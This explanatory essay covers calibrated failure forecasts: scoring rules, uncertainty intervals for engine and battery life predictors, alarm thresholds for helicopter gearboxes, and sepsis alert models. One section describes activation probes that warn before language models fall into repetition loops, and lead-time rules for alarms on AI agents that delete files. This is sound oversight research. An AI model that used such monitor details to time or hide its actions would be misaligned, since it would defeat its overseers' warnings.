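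A proper scoring rule avoids this kind of gaming. It is a score that forecasters optimize, on average, by stating the probabilities they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster believes that a part has a chance *q* of failing before the next inspection but states *p*, the expected score is

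*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the stated probability, and the second is zero only when *p* = *q*. Overstating or understating confidence therefore makes the expected score worse.

The Brier score also reflects both calibration and discrimination. In the earlier example of 100 bearings, the well-informed forecaster scores 0.071, the base-rate forecaster 0.090 and the alarmist 0.126. The alarmist ranks the bearings well but still scores worse than the base-rate forecaster, who gives every bearing the same 10% chance of failure.

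A proper score for 90% intervals adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. If the true RUL is 50, an interval from 0 to 1,000 scores 1,000, the single number 45 scores 100, and an interval from 35 to 60 scores 25.

The *β* rule is not a proper scoring rule. The forecaster with 45% of the probability inside the bounds could pass the test by reporting a standard deviation of 14 cycles instead of 17, without learning anything about the part. It makes more sense to check the probabilities with a proper score and, separately, whether the forecast arrived in time.

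### Scoring AI warnings by lead time

Studies of AI warning systems often report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a measure of discrimination that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A monitor that never gives a warning can still have an AUROC near 1.

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) showed this with language models that sometimes get stuck repeating themselves until they reach a length limit. A rule that only checked whether a response had reached the limit had an AUROC of about 0.999, but it fired only after the loop had used up the remaining space. They also tested probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold so that about 5% of healthy responses would raise an alarm, then measured how many tokens (words or pieces of words) before or after the start of the loop the first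 alarm came.

| Language model | Probe's AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Same, for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The Mistral probe detects loops well but seldom predicts them. Even the 172 tokens of warning on Apertus are enough for only some actions. Software could stop the response at the next token, but a person watching the text appear would probably have only seconds to react.

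Hospitals have tested early warnings on a much larger scale. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the records company Epic on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases and scored the individual predictions over three time horizons. The ranges below are across the four sites.

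| Sepsis occurs within | AUROC | Alerts to check per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.75–0.86 | 24–69 |
| 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 21–35 |
| The hospital stay | 0.72–0.83 | 4–8 |

The model ranks patients somewhat less well over longer horizons, but more of its alerts are correct because more patients have time to develop sepsis. A nurse deciding whom to examine now and a team drawing up a watchlist would need different rows of this table.

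Among patients the model caught, the median alert came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before they met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the site. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria within their first hour, because the model can't score patients reliably before a blood count is available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of the model's accuracy, but they would be misses for a hospital, and counting them as misses lowers the share of cases caught from 60% to between 42% and 54%.

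The event from which lead time is measured also matters. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) shows that a model can have perfect discrimination and an arbitrarily long lead before an event, yet alert only after clinicians have recognized the problem. It could do this by using their orders as inputs. Wong and colleagues therefore also measured the lead before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The median leads fell to 1.4–7.1 hours, and AUROC for whole encounters fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

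A second study of the same model gave a less clear answer. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.89 on the sepsis definition used to train the model. AUROC didn't fall when they counted only predictions made before the first culture or antibiotic order. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, while another measure, which reflects how many alerts are correct, rose. The lactate restriction may therefore have changed the mix of patients as well as the timing.

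Comparing separate studies is a poor way to learn how accuracy changes with lead time. In the systematic review *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, models that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead had a higher pooled AUROC (0.926) than those with shorter lead times (0.894). Predicting further ahead is unlikely to be easier, and the studies defined their prediction windows differently. The uncertainty ranges also overlapped widely.

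In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replayed intensive-care records to an agent based on language models. They counted an alert for a coming treatment only if it came after the first evidence that the patient needed the treatment and before the treatment began. The agent caught 78.7% of 61 treatment starts, compared with 41.0% for a simpler agent using the same language model. In a separate review of 46 selected alerts, which came a median of 4.84 hours before treatment, physicians judged 82.6% of the alert times appropriate.

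The start of treatment only approximates the time when predictions stop being useful, since the best time to act may have passed before then. The cutoff is clearer for an AI agent that can delete files. If there is no backup, a warning has to arrive before the delete command runs, and a correct alarm after that should count as a miss.

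## How well do learned failure predictors know their own uncertainty?

A neural network trained in the ordinary way to predict remaining useful life (RUL) outputs a single number, such as "120 cycles", with no indication of whether the sensor readings resemble thousands of earlier ones or none. Many machine-learning papers report only this number. In the review by Salinas-Camus and colleagues, papers on Bayesian filters, the family that includes the particle filter, were the most likely to report uncertainty.

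Researchers who do report intervals rarely test them properly. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023), most prognostics researchers judge intervals by eye, checking whether they narrow over time and contain the true RUL near the end.

Engineers can compute an interval for a learned prediction in several ways. Each method accounts for some sources of uncertainty but not others, so two networks with similar errors can have 95% intervals with very different coverage.

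### Intervals from the model itself

The simplest change is to give the network two outputs, a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*², which together describe a bell curve. If *y* is the true value, training minimizes the sum over all cases of

½ ln *σ*² + (*y* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²)

The first term penalizes a wide curve, and the second penalizes errors that are large compared with *σ*. If *μ* is wrong by 20 cycles, the total penalty is 9.6 when *σ* is 5, 3.5 when it is 20, and 4.4 when it is 80. The network therefore does best when *σ* matches its typical error on similar inputs.

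This method leaves out uncertainty about the network's parameters. Other parameters might have fitted the training data equally well but given different predictions, which matters most when few machines have failed. A flexible network can also fit its training cases more closely than it will fit new ones, which makes the *σ* it learns too small.

Monte Carlo dropout is meant to estimate uncertainty in a network's parameters. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units, originally to keep it from memorizing its training data. If engineers leave dropout on after training and run the same input many times, the predictions vary, and their spread gives an interval. The method is popular because it takes only a few lines of code.

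The spread shows how much the thinned networks disagree, but it leaves out the noise in the data unless the network also outputs a variance. It also depends on the share of units that engineers choose to switch off. When Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou raised that share from 0.3 to 0.9, the weighted spread of their intervals more than quadrupled, while the typical error rose only from 1.19 to 1.63 cycles. Errors that small are unrealistic, because the network received each engine's whole record at once, padded to a fixed length by repeating the last reading, so the input showed when the engine had failed. Salinas-Camus and colleagues warn that several published RUL networks used shares of 0.25 or less, which tend to give intervals that are too narrow.

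A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained from a different random start. If each network outputs a mean and a variance, the combined variance is

average of the variances + variance of the means

Suppose three networks predict 50, 60 and 70 cycles, with standard deviations of 8, 10 and 8. The combined prediction is their mean, 60. Its variance is the average of the networks' variances (76), which reflects noise in the data, plus the variance of their predictions (67), which reflects disagreement between the networks. The total is 143, for a standard deviation of about 12. This disagreement doesn't show an error that all the networks share, as with the 100 models of the wind turbine bearing.

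A Gaussian process predicts a new case from the training cases most similar to it, and its uncertainty grows with distance from them. For the most common measure of similarity and a single noise-free training case at distance *d*, the standard deviation is

*s* × √(1 − exp(−*d*² / *l*²))

where *s* is the standard deviation before any data and *l* sets how quickly similarity fades. At a distance of half *l*, the standard deviation is 47% of *s*. At twice *l*, it is 99%. An unfamiliar input therefore gets a wide interval, provided that the chosen distance reflects differences that matter for failure. The standard method also becomes very slow with large datasets, because it has to invert a matrix with one row for every training case.

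Nemani and colleagues compared these methods on 169 lithium-ion battery cells, 41 of which they used for training. On the test cells most like the training cells, the ensemble, dropout and the Gaussian process had typical errors of 137 to 150 cycles. Their calibration differed much more. The average gap between stated and observed confidence was 7 percentage points for the Gaussian process, 11 for the ensemble and 24 for dropout, which was overconfident. Part of dropout's disadvantage came from the setup, because its network output only an RUL, while each network in the ensemble also output a variance.

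The ranking was less stable in a second test, which used three simulated aircraft engines. The ensemble's gap was about 6 points on one engine and 15 on the other two. Dropout's gap ranged from 12 to 25 points, and on one engine it was smaller than the ensemble's. Nemani and colleagues did not tune each method separately, so neither test establishes which method is best.

### Correcting the intervals after training

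Xu and Zio note in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction of Remaining Useful Life in Complex Systems* that a 95% interval from a Bayesian model typically does not cover 95% of the true values, because both the model and the calculation are approximate. Recalibration adjusts the intervals using cases that were not in the training data.

In a simple version, engineers divide each held-out error by the stated *σ* and multiply every future *σ* by the root mean square of these ratios. If errors are typically twice as large as *σ*, every interval doubles in width. A more flexible version relabels the intervals. If the model's "98%" intervals contained only 90% of the held-out values, engineers report them as 90% intervals.

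A single correction can be right on average but wrong in each part of the data. Suppose *σ* is half the right size near failure and twice the right size for new engines, with equal numbers of cases in each group. The correction factor is then about 1.5, which leaves the intervals near failure too narrow and makes those for new engines even wider. Salinas-Camus and colleagues raise this objection to one recalibrated RUL network, and add that a flexible correction can overfit a small set of held-out cases.

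Split conformal prediction works directly with the held-out errors and doesn't assume that they follow a bell curve. For a target coverage of 1 − *α*, the steps are:

1. Divide the available cases into a training set and a calibration set of *n* cases.
2. Train any predictor on the training set.
3. Record the size of its error on each calibration case.
4. Sort these errors and take the *k*-th smallest, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉. The brackets mean "round up."
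5. Use that error as the half-width of the interval around every new prediction.

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, *k* is 90. This works because, if the new case's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks when sorted with the 99 old ones, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest and therefore within the interval.

The "+ 1" matters when there are few calibration cases. *ConformaDecompose* (Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler version that takes the 1 − *α* quantile of the calibration errors. With 20 cases and a target of 95%, that would be the 19th smallest error, which guarantees coverage of only 19/21, or about 90%. The full formula selects the 20th smallest error, which guarantees 20/21, or about 95%.

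With fewer than 19 calibration cases, the formula for 95% coverage requires an error larger than any on record, so no finite interval has the guarantee. A 99% interval needs at least 99 cases. This is a severe limit in prognostics. The PRONOSTIA bearing dataset, which most of the bearing studies in the review used, contains 17 run-to-failure records. Even if engineers used all 17 for calibration and trained the model on other data, they couldn't construct a finite interval with guaranteed 95% coverage.

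The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. With 19 cases, the half-width of a 95% interval is the largest error among them. There is about a 14% chance that this error is small enough to leave the true coverage below 90%.

Coverage is also an average over predictions. Yapicioglu and colleagues point out that a single threshold mixes errors from parts of the data that may have little in common. So the misses can still be concentrated near failure.

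Xu and Zio trained a second model to predict the size of each prediction's error, and scaled the intervals by that estimate. They also weighted the calibration cases by their order in time. They tested this on simulated engines with six kinds of predictor, and the intervals became narrower near failure, where the predictions were more accurate. Engineers can also calibrate each group separately, but then every group needs at least 19 calibration cases of its own for a 95% interval.

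### Why one engine counts as one case

The ranking argument relies on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the probabilities. Engines drawn at random from one fleet satisfy this assumption, but an engine that flies in harsher conditions than the rest may not.

Exchangeability also fails, less obviously, when engineers count every sensor reading as a separate case. An engine that runs for 200 cycles supplies 200 readings, but the prediction errors for those readings are closely related. If the engine is unusually durable, nearly every prediction will place its failure too early.

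In an extreme case, the error is the same throughout each engine's life but differs between engines. Five calibration engines with 200 readings each then supply 1,000 errors but only five different values. For 95% coverage, the formula selects the 951st smallest error, which belongs to the worst of the five engines. A sixth engine has a one-in-six chance of being worse than that, so the true coverage is about 83%. If the interval misses for the sixth engine, it misses at all 200 of that engine's readings, so the operator can't count on a later prediction to correct an earlier one.

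Engineers can avoid this problem by taking one error from each calibration engine. If they choose a random moment in each engine's life, the guarantee applies to a random moment in the life of a new engine. If they take the largest error over each engine's life, they get a wider band that contains the true RUL throughout the lives of the stated share of engines. Both versions need at least 19 calibration engines for a 95% interval.

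Engineers also have to keep all of an engine's readings together, in either the training set or the calibration set. Otherwise the model will have trained on other readings from the calibration engines, and its errors on them will be misleadingly small. The same applies to repeated measurements from one patient, or to the steps in one AI agent's task.

### A comparison on simulated engines

Much of the evidence about learned RUL predictors comes from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of turbofan engines that has become a standard benchmark. Its records contain 21 sensor readings and three operating settings for each cycle. The simplest of its four parts, FD001, has 100 engines that run until they fail and another 100 whose records stop before failure. All 200 run under the same operating condition and develop a fault in the high-pressure compressor. The other parts have two types of fault, six operating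 conditions, or both.

Salinas-Camus and colleagues criticize the field's reliance on this dataset because most papers use only FD001, few real operators have 100 failure records, and a simulator simplifies how engines wear.

Their own comparison also used FD001, with 64 engines for training and 16 for testing. They gave three models the readings of a single sensor:

- **A neural network.** This was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a design for sequences. It received three readings at a time, and its intervals came from Monte Carlo dropout.
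- **An adaptive hidden semi-Markov model.** This model divides an engine's life into seven stages of damage and learns how long each one usually lasts. If an engine passes through a stage unusually fast or slowly, the model adjusts the expected length of the next one.
- **A particle filter.** It started from curves fitted to similar training engines and extended them to the failure threshold.

All the intervals were nominally 95%. The typical error below is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. The widths are rough conversions from the published weighted spread, assuming an engine lasts 200 cycles, and they give more weight to later cycles.

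| Model | Typical error (cycles) | Coverage | Approximate interval width (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 38 | 33% | 35 |
| Semi-Markov model | 34 | 97% | 160 |
| Particle filter | 24 | 17% | 20 |

The particle filter had the lowest error and the worst coverage. The semi-Markov model had nearly the right coverage, but Salinas-Camus and colleagues judged its intervals too wide to inform decisions. They found the same weakness in earlier work on models of this kind, including one that gave an interval of 80 to 300 cycles for an engine with about 200 left.

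The LSTM's coverage was poor because its intervals were too narrow. They extended about 17 cycles on either side of predictions that were typically wrong by 38. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 35% would be smaller than 17 cycles, close to the 33% coverage observed. The disagreement that dropout measured was therefore only a small part of the network's real uncertainty.

On the same bell-curve assumption, correct 95% intervals would be about 150 cycles wide for the LSTM, 135 for the semi-Markov model and 95 for the particle filter. So the semi-Markov intervals were wide mainly because the model's predictions were poor. Recalibrating the particle filter might well have produced the most useful intervals, although its accuracy varied the most from engine to engine.

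Salinas-Camus and colleagues tuned all three models for accuracy, not coverage. They note that engineers could widen the LSTM's intervals by changing the dropout share, and the particle filter's by changing its noise settings, though this might reduce accuracy. They also caution that the comparison may be unfair, because the LSTM's intervals reflect uncertainty about the model while the semi-Markov intervals reflect chance variation between engines. All the models received the same information from a single sensor, but neural networks usually do better with many sensors.

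The test set also had only 16 engines, so if the true values for one engine fell entirely outside its intervals, average coverage would drop by 6 percentage points. A result of 97% is therefore indistinguishable from the 95% target, but one or two unusual engines could not explain results of 33% and 17%. The test engines had the same type of fault as the training engines, which is the easiest case.

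### Why other studies report better coverage

In *Rethinking RUL Prediction*, Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou repeated the comparison with another LSTM, again using 64 engines for training and 16 for testing. This time the 95% intervals covered 98% of the true values. The new network used nine sensors instead of one and took in ten readings at a time instead of three. It also output a mean and a standard deviation, and the researchers added the spread from 100 runs with dropout.

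Coverage improved mostly because the intervals were wider. The typical error fell only from 38 to 34 cycles, which would have raised coverage to about 40% if the intervals had stayed as narrow as before. They most likely widened because the network now included the noise that dropout alone had missed, but the experiment changed too many things at once to isolate the cause.

Even with the wider intervals, the new network scored better than the semi-Markov model on the continuous ranked probability score, at 14.8 against 19.5. This is a proper scoring rule for whole distributions, and lower is better. The semi-Markov model again covered 97%. The network's distributions were therefore more informative overall, but the researchers still described both models' intervals as wide.

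Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, reports coverage of 93.5% to 95.2% for 95% intervals across all four parts of C-MAPSS. Sharma's network outputs a mean and a variance but uses neither dropout at prediction time nor an ensemble, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about the network's parameters. Several differences in the data and the test could help explain why coverage is so much higher than the first LSTM's 33%.

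Sharma's network received data from 12 sensors and the operating settings over 30 cycles. Its typical error on FD001 was 16 cycles, less than half that of either LSTM. Sharma also capped remaining useful life in the training data at 125 cycles, so the network did not have to learn the difference between an engine with 150 cycles left and one with 250. That difference is very hard to predict early in an engine's life, when the sensors show little wear.

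The scoring differed too. Sharma scored one prediction per test engine, at the point where its record stopped, while Salinas-Camus and colleagues scored predictions throughout each engine's life, including the difficult early cycles. Their test is more informative about how a predictor would perform in continuous use. Sharma's is better for estimating coverage in one respect, because the 100 test engines in FD001 are 100 separate cases. Even so, with 100 engines the observed coverage of a perfectly calibrated model would typically vary by about 2 percentage points.

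Sharma's figures also have a problem. The average stated standard deviation on FD001 was 8.4 cycles, so a typical 95% interval extended about 16.5 cycles either way. If the errors were bell-shaped with a typical size of 16.2 cycles, intervals of that width would cover only about 69% of them.

Intervals that widen for difficult cases could in principle explain some of the gap. Sharma's errors ranged from about 5 cycles for engines with 30 or fewer cycles left to 19 for those with more than 80. But if the stated standard deviation had matched the actual error in each range, it would have averaged about 15 cycles, nearly twice the published figure. A list of the 100 predictions, with their standard deviations and the true values, would be enough to check the coverage.

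## When is a failure probability high enough to raise an alarm?

Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster puts the chance that a helicopter gearbox has a dangerous fault at 2%. Someone still has to decide whether to ground the helicopter. An alarm will probably be a false alarm (a warning when there is no fault), but staying silent risks a missed detection (a fault with no warning). The right choice depends on how much worse a missed detection is than a false alarm.

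### The cost-based threshold

Let *p* be the probability of a fault, C_false the cost of a false alarm, and C_miss the extra loss when a fault goes undetected. Assume for now that an alarm always averts that loss. Raising the alarm then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

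If a missed failure is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is a 1% probability of failure. Grounding a helicopter at 2% is therefore correct, even though 49 out of 50 such alarms will be false.

According to Mosher, Huff and Barszcz in *Analysis of In-Flight Vibration Measurements from Helicopter Transmissions*, an operator who receives a false alarm takes the machine out of service, inspects it thoroughly, perhaps dismantles it, and loses business in the meantime. A crash is harder to price, but choosing an alarm threshold implies a price even if the operator never states one. Raising alarms only when the probability of failure exceeds 5%, for example, treats a missed failure as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

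An alarm doesn't always prevent the loss, since a mechanic may fail to find the fault. If alarms prevent it only half the time, C_miss in the formula is halved, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%.

The rule compares a stated probability with a ratio of costs, so it requires calibrated probabilities. A forecaster who doubles every probability will raise alarms once the true chance of a fault passes 0.5%, when an alarm costs about 1 unit and averts an average loss of only 0.5. A forecaster who halves every probability will stay silent until the true chance reaches 2%, when an alarm would avert an average loss of about 2 units. Both forecasters still rank the flights in the correct order of risk, so a measure of discrimination would not reveal either problem.

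An operator who knew about the doubling could correct for it by moving the threshold to 2%, but detecting it takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 flights given a 1% chance of a fault, there should be about ten faults if the forecaster is calibrated and about five if it doubles the probabilities. Even with perfect calibration, there is about a 7% chance of five or fewer faults.

### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

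Many monitors give only a yes or a no. To estimate the probability of a fault from an alarm, an operator also needs the base rate, which is how common faults are regardless of whether an alarm has sounded.

Suppose a fault is present on 1 flight in 10,000. A monitor detects 95% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy flights. In a million flights, it will detect 95 of the 100 faults and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about 1 alarm in 106 is real.

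The alarms may still be worth acting on. Each one raises the probability of a fault from 0.01% to 0.94%, and whether that justifies grounding the helicopter depends on the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 99, the threshold is 1%, so the probability falls just short. If a miss cost 999 units, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the operator should act on every alarm.

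Engineers can also change the monitor's own threshold. Dempsey, Keller and Wade (2008), in *Signal Detection Theory Applied to Helicopter Transmission Diagnostic Thresholds*, compared the options for US Army helicopters with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. They also measured how far apart healthy and faulty readings are:

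*d*′ = |*z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)|

Here *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. For rates of 95% and 1%, *d*′ is about 4. If both kinds of reading follow bell curves of equal width, the same monitor could operate at the other thresholds below. The costs are again 1 and 99, and all counts are per million flights.

| False-alarm rate | Faults detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Total cost |
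|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 10,500 |
| 0.1% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 2,900 |
| 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 37% | 4,100 |
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | – | 9,900 |

At the most sensitive setting, acting on every alarm costs more than having no monitor. At the best of these settings, the monitor misses 19% of faults, and more than 90% of its alarms are false. The AUROC is 0.998 throughout because neither axis of the ROC curve depends on how common faults are.

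A yes-or-no alarm also doesn't show how far a reading is above the threshold. At the most sensitive setting, a reading that barely triggers the alarm implies a fault probability of about 0.04%, while a reading far above the threshold implies a much higher one. An operator who saw the probability instead could act only when it was high.

These figures depend on the extreme tail of the healthy readings, where engineers have the least data. Dempsey, Keller and Wade used bell curves for their demonstration but allowed for other shapes. If healthy readings reach extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts, the real false-alarm rate could be many times higher than the calculated one.

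### Waiting for a second or third exceedance

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several readings have passed the threshold. Suppose the monitor in the example requires readings past the threshold on three flights in a row. If its errors were independent from flight to flight, the false-alarm rate would fall from 1% to one in a million (0.01³), and the detection rate from 95% to 86% (0.95³). About 99% of alarms would then be real.

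A less strict rule would raise an alarm after three exceedances in any four flights. On the same assumption, it would detect almost 99% of faults, and 96% of its alarms would be real.

But the errors are not independent, because the causes of false alarms tend to last. A loose sensor will still be loose on the next flight, and a healthy gearbox that vibrates unusually will keep doing so. If one false alarm in ten has a lasting cause like these, those alarms will pass the three-flight test every time, and only about 1 alarm in 13 will be real, instead of 99 in 100.

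Missed detections can also repeat from flight to flight. If the monitor misses 5% of faults because they hardly affect the vibration it measures, it won't detect them on later flights either.

The rule also delays the alarm by at least two flights after the first exceedance. At the rough hazard rate given earlier for a damaged aviation part, one in a thousand per hour, two flights of two hours each add a 0.4% chance of failure. That is a small risk compared with the benefit of avoiding thousands of false alarms. But a fault that can destroy the gearbox within two flights may do so before the alarm is raised.

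### Thresholds in helicopter fleets

Vibration health monitoring (VHM) detects damage in helicopter rotors and gearboxes from their vibration. It is part of a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), which calculates several condition indicators for each component and traditionally compares each indicator with its own threshold.

Tucker and Dempsey (2016), in *Health Monitoring Survey of Bell 412EP Transmissions*, checked such thresholds against the actual condition of parts from 20 helicopters, 12 with confirmed faults and eight with no known faults. They sorted the readings into healthy and faulty groups, estimated the probabilities of false alarms and missed detections, and used ROC analysis to choose better thresholds. The method worked poorly for indicators that changed slowly, because a slowly growing fault has no obvious moment at which its readings should start to count as faulty.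 They therefore recommended a version of ROC analysis that takes time into account.

The sample limits what the survey can show. The condition indicators had detected all twelve faults, so the sample excludes any faults the indicators never respond to. Even without that bias, a threshold that caught all twelve could miss about a fifth of faults in the long run. Because 60% of the sample was faulty, 99% of alarms from the monitor in the earlier example would be correct here, compared with 1% in a fleet where faults are rare.

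In 2002, mechanics found a large crack in a gear inside a Super Puma's main gearbox. Several vibration indicators had shown trends, but none stood out enough from the rest of the fleet to trigger an alert. The mechanics had removed the gearbox only because a second crack happened to shed a piece of metal, which set off a different warning. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) later commissioned a test on a whole working fleet.

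The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes the learned anomaly detector that GE Aviation built in response. For each component, the detector models the normal combinations of several indicators and scores how well new readings fit. Past records contained unknown faults, so the developers removed the parts of each model that looked unrepresentative of normal behavior. The first version raised an alert only if at least three of the last four readings passed the threshold. On the old records, the detector would have flagged the cracked gear about 40 hours before the gearbox was removed, but this case had prompted the project and was the developers' key test.

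Bristow Helicopters then ran the detector alongside the existing monitor on its Super Puma fleet.

| | First trial (2006) | Second trial (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Alerts from the existing monitor | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| Alerts from the anomaly detector | 1,484 | 1,509 |
| Alerts at a stricter threshold | – | 587 |

In the second trial, the detector gave about 14% fewer alerts per flying hour than the existing monitor. However, the existing monitor's count leaves out the effect of a new, optional persistence filter.

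The trials could not measure a false-alarm rate, so fewer alerts may not have meant fewer false ones. Bristow never received a report on the internal condition of any part it had removed. For the first trial's case studies, the CAA therefore counted an alert as correct if the operator decided that maintenance was needed and the readings then returned to normal.

The alert threshold in the second trial was a "probability of anomaly" of 0.90. This number can't be used in the cost formula because it measures how unusual a reading is, not how likely the part is to be damaged. Many of the unusual readings came from faulty instruments.

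Raising the threshold to 0.98 would have cut the alerts by 61% and kept 14 of 15 example cases. The lost case was a vibrating oil cooler fan that the operator had replaced. The 14 out of 15 is not a detection rate, because the examples included instrument faults, four alerts that nobody could explain and one false or premature alert. The examples also came mostly from alerts that the detector had already raised, so they provide little evidence about faults it missed.

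The trials also show why repeated exceedances are weak evidence of damage. One faulty data-processing unit set off alerts on several components, and when engineers moved it to another helicopter, the alerts moved with it. In the first trial, a few aircraft produced most of the alerts in most categories, which the CAA reasonably took as a sign that the alerts were not random. But non-random alerts can still come from a persistent instrument fault, which satisfies a three-out-of-four rule as easily as a cracked gear does.

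In the first trial, the detector, which combined several indicators, missed damage to three tail rotor bearings that the existing monitor had caught from a single indicator. The other seven indicators in the model may have diluted the signal. The developers later added a model with only two indicators, and it flagged the recorded data.

### Filters tuned on a few faults

Later researchers have tried to remove false alarms after a monitor raises them. In *A Time-Frequency Analysis Based Filtering Policy for False Alarm Removal*, Leoni, Palman and Tanelli trained a filter on healthy vibration signals from two AW169 helicopters. When the monitor raises an alarm, the filter scores how far the stored signal is from the healthy ones. The scores were 3.83 and 4.36 on the days inspectors reported the faults, and no more than 0.34 for the false alarms. Leoni and colleagues report that the filter removed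 all the false alarms.

However, each helicopter had only one fault, and a filter that suppressed half of all real faults would still have a one-in-four chance of keeping both. The cutoff is also unclear. The written rule accepts any alarm with a score above zero, which would let through some false alarms on the second helicopter. A higher cutoff would remove them, but one that works is easy to find after seeing the scores.

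The definition of a false alarm matters even more. Leoni and colleagues counted readings as fault-related only if they came from the affected component in the week of the fault. A correct warning two weeks earlier would therefore count as a false alarm, and a filter that suppressed it would score better.

*Flight-State-Driven Threshold Optimization Framework for Rotorcraft HUMS* (2025) uses 45 flight measurements to judge whether a helicopter was flying normally. If it wasn't, the method raises the vibration threshold by up to half, because hard maneuvers can shake a healthy gearbox. Outside the periods around known faults, the share of flights with an alarm fell from 20% to 3%. Simpler ways of resetting the old thresholds also reduced this share substantially, but they sometimes removed alarms near the faults too. Even at 3%, if a fault were present on 1 flight in 10,000, only about 1 alarm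 in 300 would be real.

The new thresholds still caught the verified faults, but there were few, all from one operator and one type of helicopter. The method might miss a different fault. The flight measurements include oil temperature and pressure, which a failing gearbox can change. The method could then treat the effects of damage as signs of an unusual flight and raise the threshold when it should stay low. The study also labeled an alarm false if maintenance found no defect, so an alarm caused by damage too small for an inspector to find would count as false.

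Small samples are common in this field. Camerini, Coppotelli and Bendisch, in *Fault detection in operating helicopter drivetrain components*, validated their method on one helicopter with one damaged gear, and a follow-up CAA study of tail rotors covered three failures. These studies show that a filter can work on particular faults, but not that it rarely suppresses others. If a filter suppressed none of 59 independent faults, engineers could be 95% confident that it suppresses fewer than one in 20.

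### The same arithmetic in a hospital

Sepsis is far more common among hospital patients than cracked gears are among helicopters, so a hospital alarm has an easier task in this respect. The first version of Epic's sepsis model still performed poorly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 18% of the stays but caught only 33% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

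Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught 18% of the cases. The model's main problem was its weak signal rather than the rarity of sepsis. An alert roughly doubled the odds of sepsis, whereas an alarm from the hypothetical gearbox monitor multiplied the odds of a fault by 95.

Epic had reported better results. One of the researchers explained in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two analyses defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

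The revised model ranks patients much better than the first version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUROC of 0.86 for whole hospital stays, compared with 0.63 for the first version in the Michigan study. Still, only 14.5% of alerts were correct at the threshold tested. The two studies used different patients and thresholds, so the small increase from 12% is weak evidence that the revision made alerts more accurate.

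When the researchers evaluated each prediction separately, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and only about 4% of alerts were correct, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A monitor that scores a patient repeatedly has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each score had an independent 1% chance of doing so, about 40% of healthy patients would receive at least one false alarm over 50 scores. Real scores for the same patient are correlated, so fewer patients would receive a false alarm, but those who did could receive many.

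This agrees with the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, who found that only a small share of the revised model's alerts were correct and that its performance varied widely between hospitals. They recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients and silence some alerts to reduce the burden. Silencing repeat alerts saves staff time, but it doesn't reduce the number of patients the model wrongly flags at least once.

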